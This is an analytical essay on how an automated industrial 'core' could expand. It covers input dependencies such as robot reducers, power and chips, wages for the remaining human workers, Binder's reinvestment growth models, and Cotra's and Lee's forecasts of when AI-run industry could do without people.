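*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* suggests that AI could direct people through unfamiliar manual jobs, so they would need little training. This is plausible for much of the remaining work. Most adults can already plug in a cable by touch, and an AI system could tell them which cable and where. The suggestion is less convincing for jobs where a mistake is dangerous, such as work on high-voltage equipment, and for jobs that depend on a practised feel for the material. A novice who is told how tight a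 fitting should be still has to learn to recognise it.

The freed workers may also be in the wrong place. An office worker in Sydney is little help when a crusher breaks in the outback. Having people operate robots remotely doesn't solve this, because the jobs left to humans are the ones robot hands aren't good enough to do. Crews could fly in, as they already do at Australian mines, or the core's sites could be built near cities. Robots could also ship broken modules to a town for people to repair, which works for a motor or a control cabinet but not for a buried pipe or a furnace lining.

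All this would make the remaining workers expensive, but a core could afford to pay them well. In the invented core, wages were originally 30 cents per dollar of output. If people did a twentieth of the work at the same pay, wages would fall to 1.5 cents and the core would grow by 38 percent a year, ignoring the cost of robots. If their pay then rose tenfold, wages would rise to 15 cents and growth would still be 21 percent. High pay would draw people from other jobs and encourage them to train, though it couldn't shorten an apprenticeship.

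High pay would also help to eliminate the jobs. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines can do a job at any cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. A repair robot that costs $500 an hour to run isn't worth using when a mechanic costs $70 an hour, but it is when the mechanic costs $700. This supports Binder's expectation that the last tasks would not stay human for long, at least where a clumsy and expensive machine can do them. But high wages don't guarantee that engineers will automate those tasks in time. After the first 20-fold expansion, a fully employed workforce would allow another doubling only if the human share fell from 5 to 2.5 percent. To keep up the same pace, engineers would have to halve the share within 14 months, and again in the next 14.

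## In what order would the dependencies close, and how long would it take?

A young core would buy most of its inputs. As it grew, its purchases would raise the prices of inputs whose suppliers were slow to expand. It could then pay more, make those inputs itself, or redesign its products to do without them. anithite expects these rising prices to close the core's dependency chains one after another.

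### When is it worth making an input?

Suppose a core spends $1 million a year on gearboxes for its robots. To make them itself, it would use $400,000 of materials a year and need $2 million of machines and buildings. If the core can grow by 40 percent a year and a tenth of its equipment wears out each year, every dollar of capital has to earn 50 cents a year. The machines and buildings would therefore cost another $1 million a year in lost growth and wear. Making the gearboxes would cost $1.4 million a year, so the core should keep buying them.

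Making the gearboxes becomes cheaper than buying them if demand from other robot makers doubles the purchase cost to $2 million. It also becomes cheaper if a shortage of something else, such as power, has already slowed the core's growth to 10 percent a year. Each dollar of capital then has to earn only 20 cents, so making the gearboxes costs $800,000, less than their original price. A core growing at full speed should therefore own as few industries as it can, and take on more mainly when shortages slow it down.

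Gearboxes are a realistic example of a bottleneck. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so most robot joints need a precise gearbox called a reducer. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) calculates how many humanoids a year the world's present output of each component could support if robot makers got all of it. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful. There are enough motors for about 4.5 million robots a year, but two types of reducer would limit production to about 500,000, roughly 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025.

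Reducers need to be accurate to thousandths of a millimetre, but making them doesn't take a clean room, so a core with good machine tools could plausibly end the shortage by itself. Denain and Rivière think that with strong demand, ordinary manufacturers could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. The shortage also depends on how robots' hands are designed. Hands as complex as those on Tesla's current Optimus, with about 50 actuators each, could triple the number of reducers per robot, while a simple gripper needs very few.

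Redesign can also remove a dependence on people. In the comments on *The Economy is a Graph, Not a Pipeline*, anithite points out that many high-voltage parts in electric cars are stamped or rigid conductors, which machines can stack and bolt together. Refrigerator makers form insulating foam inside the cabinet instead of fitting foam sheets.

Closing one chain can make the next one easier to close. Cheaper gearboxes make robots cheaper, so it becomes worthwhile to automate more of the work in copper mines, and the copper goes into more robots. This is roughly what anithite means by "second order effects" taking over once AI is capable enough.

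But a high price only rewards whoever finds a way to make the scarce thing. The United States lost most of its natural rubber supply in the Second World War and, even with huge government spending, took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, according to Denain and Rivière. A core would face similar work with its seals, hoses and wire enamel, which its machine tools can't make.

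### From planning software to chips

*The Economy is a Graph, Not a Pipeline* gives a hypothetical timeline that starts with planning software, followed by machinery, then shortages of steel, copper and power, and finally chips. This is a sensible guess about the order in which a core could become able to supply itself, but the shortages may well arrive in a different order.

**Software** is the easiest place to start because it needs no new factories. The engineer anithite suspects that the tools of early 2026 could make many processes reliable if manufacturers used them properly. He or she expects the main delay to come from managers without engineering training, and thinks full integration will follow quickly once AI convinces or replaces them. That seems too simple, since AI's ability to find faults on a real production line is still unproven.

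The case for machinery is stronger, because machine shops can make most of their own metal parts and American toolmakers expanded about ninefold in four years during the Second World War. The first machines would still have to come from existing makers, who have many other customers. After that, the most likely obstacles would be assembly and repair, since robots are weakest at those tasks.

Power should be treated as a separate step from steel and copper. It could be a problem from the start, because power stations need a great deal of capital and data centres compete for the same electricity. Steel and copper would run short only after several doublings.

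The invented core spends 10 cents on outside inputs per dollar of output. If 4 of those cents went to electricity, a tripling of the electricity price would lower the core's growth from 40 to 30 percent a year. Metal producers would suffer more. When power prices soared in 2021 and 2022, European smelters shut about half of the EU's capacity for making new aluminium. A core that switched from copper to aluminium would therefore depend even more on cheap power. The outback site could install its own solar panels without waiting for a grid connection, but they would tie up capital that could otherwise go into faster-growing industries.

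Chips are the last dependency to close in the timeline, but they were already scarce in 2026. A chip shortage might therefore constrain the core before any other shortage does, and continue until all the other dependencies have closed.

Prices could help the core at first. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. A core that sold machine tools during this boom would get more chips for each one than it could later, when automation had made the tools cheap. Its owners would therefore benefit from signing chip contracts early, though rival buyers could do the same.

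### People who take instructions from AI

AI could direct human workers before robots are good enough to replace them. Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect this to be the first stage of an industrial explosion, because it needs better software but no new kind of machine. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones. AI would advise each of them as they worked, coordinate large teams, and look for improvements to the whole factory.

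Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They assume that individual workers become twice as productive, that better-run organisations get three times as much done, and that twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over office jobs. Together these give a factor of 12, which they round down to 10.

The evidence for these factors is uneven. Studies within companies find that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, but some of that comes from practice and strength, which an earpiece can't supply. Top companies are about three times as productive as the average company, but they may also have better products and equipment, so copying their management might not close the whole gap. Binder's figure for the best American plants is also lower.

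More importantly, producing ten times as much would take nearly ten times the steel and power. Extra shifts could get more out of the existing machines, but not ten times more. The estimate is therefore better read as how much growth a given population could staff than as a jump in output.

Even so, a sixfold rise in output per worker would cut wages in the invented core from 30 to 5 cents per dollar of output, and the core could grow by about 34 percent a year. With twice as many workers available, it could become ten times larger before running out of people. That would take about eight years, during which engineers could automate the remaining jobs.

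People would probably build the first wave of robots too. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant. Around 40,000 people would build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 would run them. Most would need no advanced skills and could train during construction. Binder likewise thinks factories might employ more people during the boom.

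Nobody knows how many people an AI-run industry would still need. Ajeya Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep AI systems running, including workers in mines, power stations and chip plants. In her debate with Lee, she suggests that a future AI population might need only thousands, who could be unskilled if AI told them what to do through an earpiece. She would like researchers to measure how many people are needed and track the number over time.

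Lee thinks thousands is far too low, because the awkward jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of the work, that person has to be in Chile. People also climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. A core could avoid some of this by using a few large sites built for robots, but its suppliers would still be spread out. But Lee accepts that AI could run a whole society through human workers a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything people do.

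### How long would the change take?

Binder's maximum growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. He has also modelled how today's economy might reach that mix, starting with a simple case.

Investors put a fixed share f of GDP, Y, into fully automated industries every year. Those industries also reinvest everything they make, so their capital K would grow at rate g even without new money:

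dK/dt = gK + fY

If Y stays constant and K starts at zero, then after t years K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1). Let k be the capital needed per unit of yearly output. The automated industries match today's output when K reaches kY, which takes

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f)

Binder gets about five years if f is 13 percent, which is about the share of GDP the United States now spends on buildings, equipment and housing. He gets about twelve years if f is 0.1 percent.

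The amount invested matters so little because growth compounds. An investment 130 times smaller needs about seven more doublings to reach the same size, which take only eight years if g is 0.6. An investment of 0.1 percent of American GDP is around $30 billion a year, less than a twentieth of what the four largest American cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026. A single company could start such an expansion without waiting for the rest of the economy to change.

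The formula treats all capital as interchangeable. It assumes that every dollar immediately buys the right machines at today's prices, and that the automated industries have no missing parts. But a real core with $30 billion a year would have to buy from suppliers that had not yet expanded.

Binder's second model deals with some of this by following 71 American industries, each with its own equipment. An imaginary planner chooses which plants to run and which to expand, while people keep consuming as much as they do now. Over a long enough period, the best plan is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to the final goal near the end, whether that goal is more electricity or more shoes. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey often saves time by taking a detour to a motorway.

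In this model, machinery and primary metals double within months, since the economy makes so little of them now. Utilities, which are mostly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries. They take 4.3 years to double at current working hours, or 2.4 years if plants run around the clock. The next doubling takes 1.9 or 1.4 years respectively, because by then the economy has many more of the machines it needs.

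Construction lags make the first doubling considerably slower. The table assumes work around the clock and gives the years until utilities double.

| Largest share of GDP reinvested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the economy can use | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

With half of GDP reinvested and a half-year lag, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

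Tearing down and reusing what the economy no longer needs would hardly help either, saving a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but most of it is in use or is housing, which is of little help in making machines. Reuse could help more with the first factories. Denain and Rivière find that a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China when speed is the priority and usually more than two years in the West, while converting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months.

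Denain and Rivière also provide a check on the number of robots in Binder's model, which passes 20 million around the fourth year. In their scenario, demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. If production in the higher range then doubled in a year, there would be roughly 10 to 25 million humanoids by the end of 2031. Binder's number is therefore optimistic but not absurd, especially as Denain and Rivière leave out robots helping to make more robots.

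The larger doubts are about the starting point. The model assumes that machines can do every job from the first day, and its planner never builds a factory that turns out to have no customers. Real investors would hesitate, and the first automated building sites would probably be slow. But the economy may already be making far more robots and chips by the time full automation is possible, which would give it a head start. Binder thinks both effects matter but doesn't estimate them.

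His broad industries could also hide a shortage of chips, so the first doubling would probably go less smoothly than the model suggests.

### Who would pay for it, and who would allow it?

The economy's owners might not choose to expand it as quickly as it could grow. Only about 18 percent of American GDP now goes into private investment, so reinvesting half would be extraordinary, though China has invested around 40 percent of its GDP for some two decades. In Binder's model, utilities would still double in under six years if people kept consuming four-fifths of output, not counting any lags.

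Binder doesn't predict which of these would happen. An arms race would push reinvestment up, while attractive new consumer goods, or a fear that there might be no future to save for, would push it down. Consumers needn't lose out for long even if reinvestment is high, because Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output could double every 20 months, and so could the flow of goods to people.

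Growth also depends on demand. *The Autofac Era*, an informal forecast, describes an economy in which machines do much of the production but human consumers still drive all economic activity. A core in that economy could expand only as fast as its customers' spending. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there is plenty of unmet need, but people must also be able to pay for the goods. If automation removed their wages, they could buy the extra goods only with other income, such as shares or government payments.

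Governments might buy the output for their own reasons. If two rival countries both double their production every year, the one that starts two years earlier will produce four times as much. Binder thinks restraint would be unstable, because a country that refused automated factories would fall behind one that built them.

This is a good argument against expecting every government to refuse, but a ban might be easier than it implies. A handful of companies make the equipment for advanced chips, so a few governments acting together could deny a core the input that is hardest to replace. Local refusals could also slow a core, because it needs mines, power lines and factories in many places, and a delay to any of them can hold up the rest.

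Countries that approve and build things quickly would have an advantage. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to develop advanced AI but still be the first to build an industrial base with it. China's short construction times make this plausible, but they are due to its experienced builders and nearby suppliers as well as its politics.

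All of this strengthens Grilo's objection that Binder has shown what is possible, not what is likely. The input-output tables don't show how much investors will risk or what governments will permit. Binder himself writes that nobody knows whether AI able to do the work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he considers a few years of slow adoption minor compared with that uncertainty.

### When could industry do without people?

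The clearest forecasts concern a stricter condition than anithite's. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) asks when AI systems and their machines could keep making more of themselves if every human died. They would have to run the mines, power stations and chip plants as well as the robot factories, without human workers or outside inputs. She wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026 that AI might reach this point within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

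Lee sees a less than 10 percent chance of this happening within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Part of the gap comes from how fast each expects the number of robots to grow. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. Denain and Rivière's production figures suggest it could happen faster. If output reached 5 to 10 million a year three years after demand jumped, and then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million after another three or four years. This doesn't resolve the difference, because Lee worries mainly about whether the robots would last and who would repair them.

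Besides robots, Cotra's forecast allows for AI that becomes far more intelligent than people and invents tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Anyone who thinks that unlikely has reason to expect a later date than she does. She expects little delay once the abilities exist, because AI companies and chipmakers would rush to automate their own work. Her argument is more convincing for AI companies, which already do this, than for their thousands of small suppliers.

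In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones along the path. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce at least something without people, however badly. It reaches "parity" when losing the machines would slow it more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when it would do better with no people at all. She believes no major industry has reached even adequacy; in farming, for example, tractors would stand idle without farmers.

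She expects AI research to go through all three within about five years. Better AI would then learn physical skills from much less data, and industry would follow as companies installed the AI and built enough robots. The industrial part of that forecast depends on how fast factories, power and spare parts could be supplied, and success in AI research is weak evidence about that.

A core could grow quickly without reaching any of these milestones. If one person could look after a thousand machines but no robot could reline a furnace, the core would fail the test of adequacy but could still double many times. A core whose machines took ten years to copy themselves could pass the test and hardly grow.

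Lee says he would forecast an earlier date if companies began making large numbers of cheap, repairable humanoids, even ones with poor hands. Cotra says she would forecast a later one if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if people were still doing the same jobs in chip plants and power stations.
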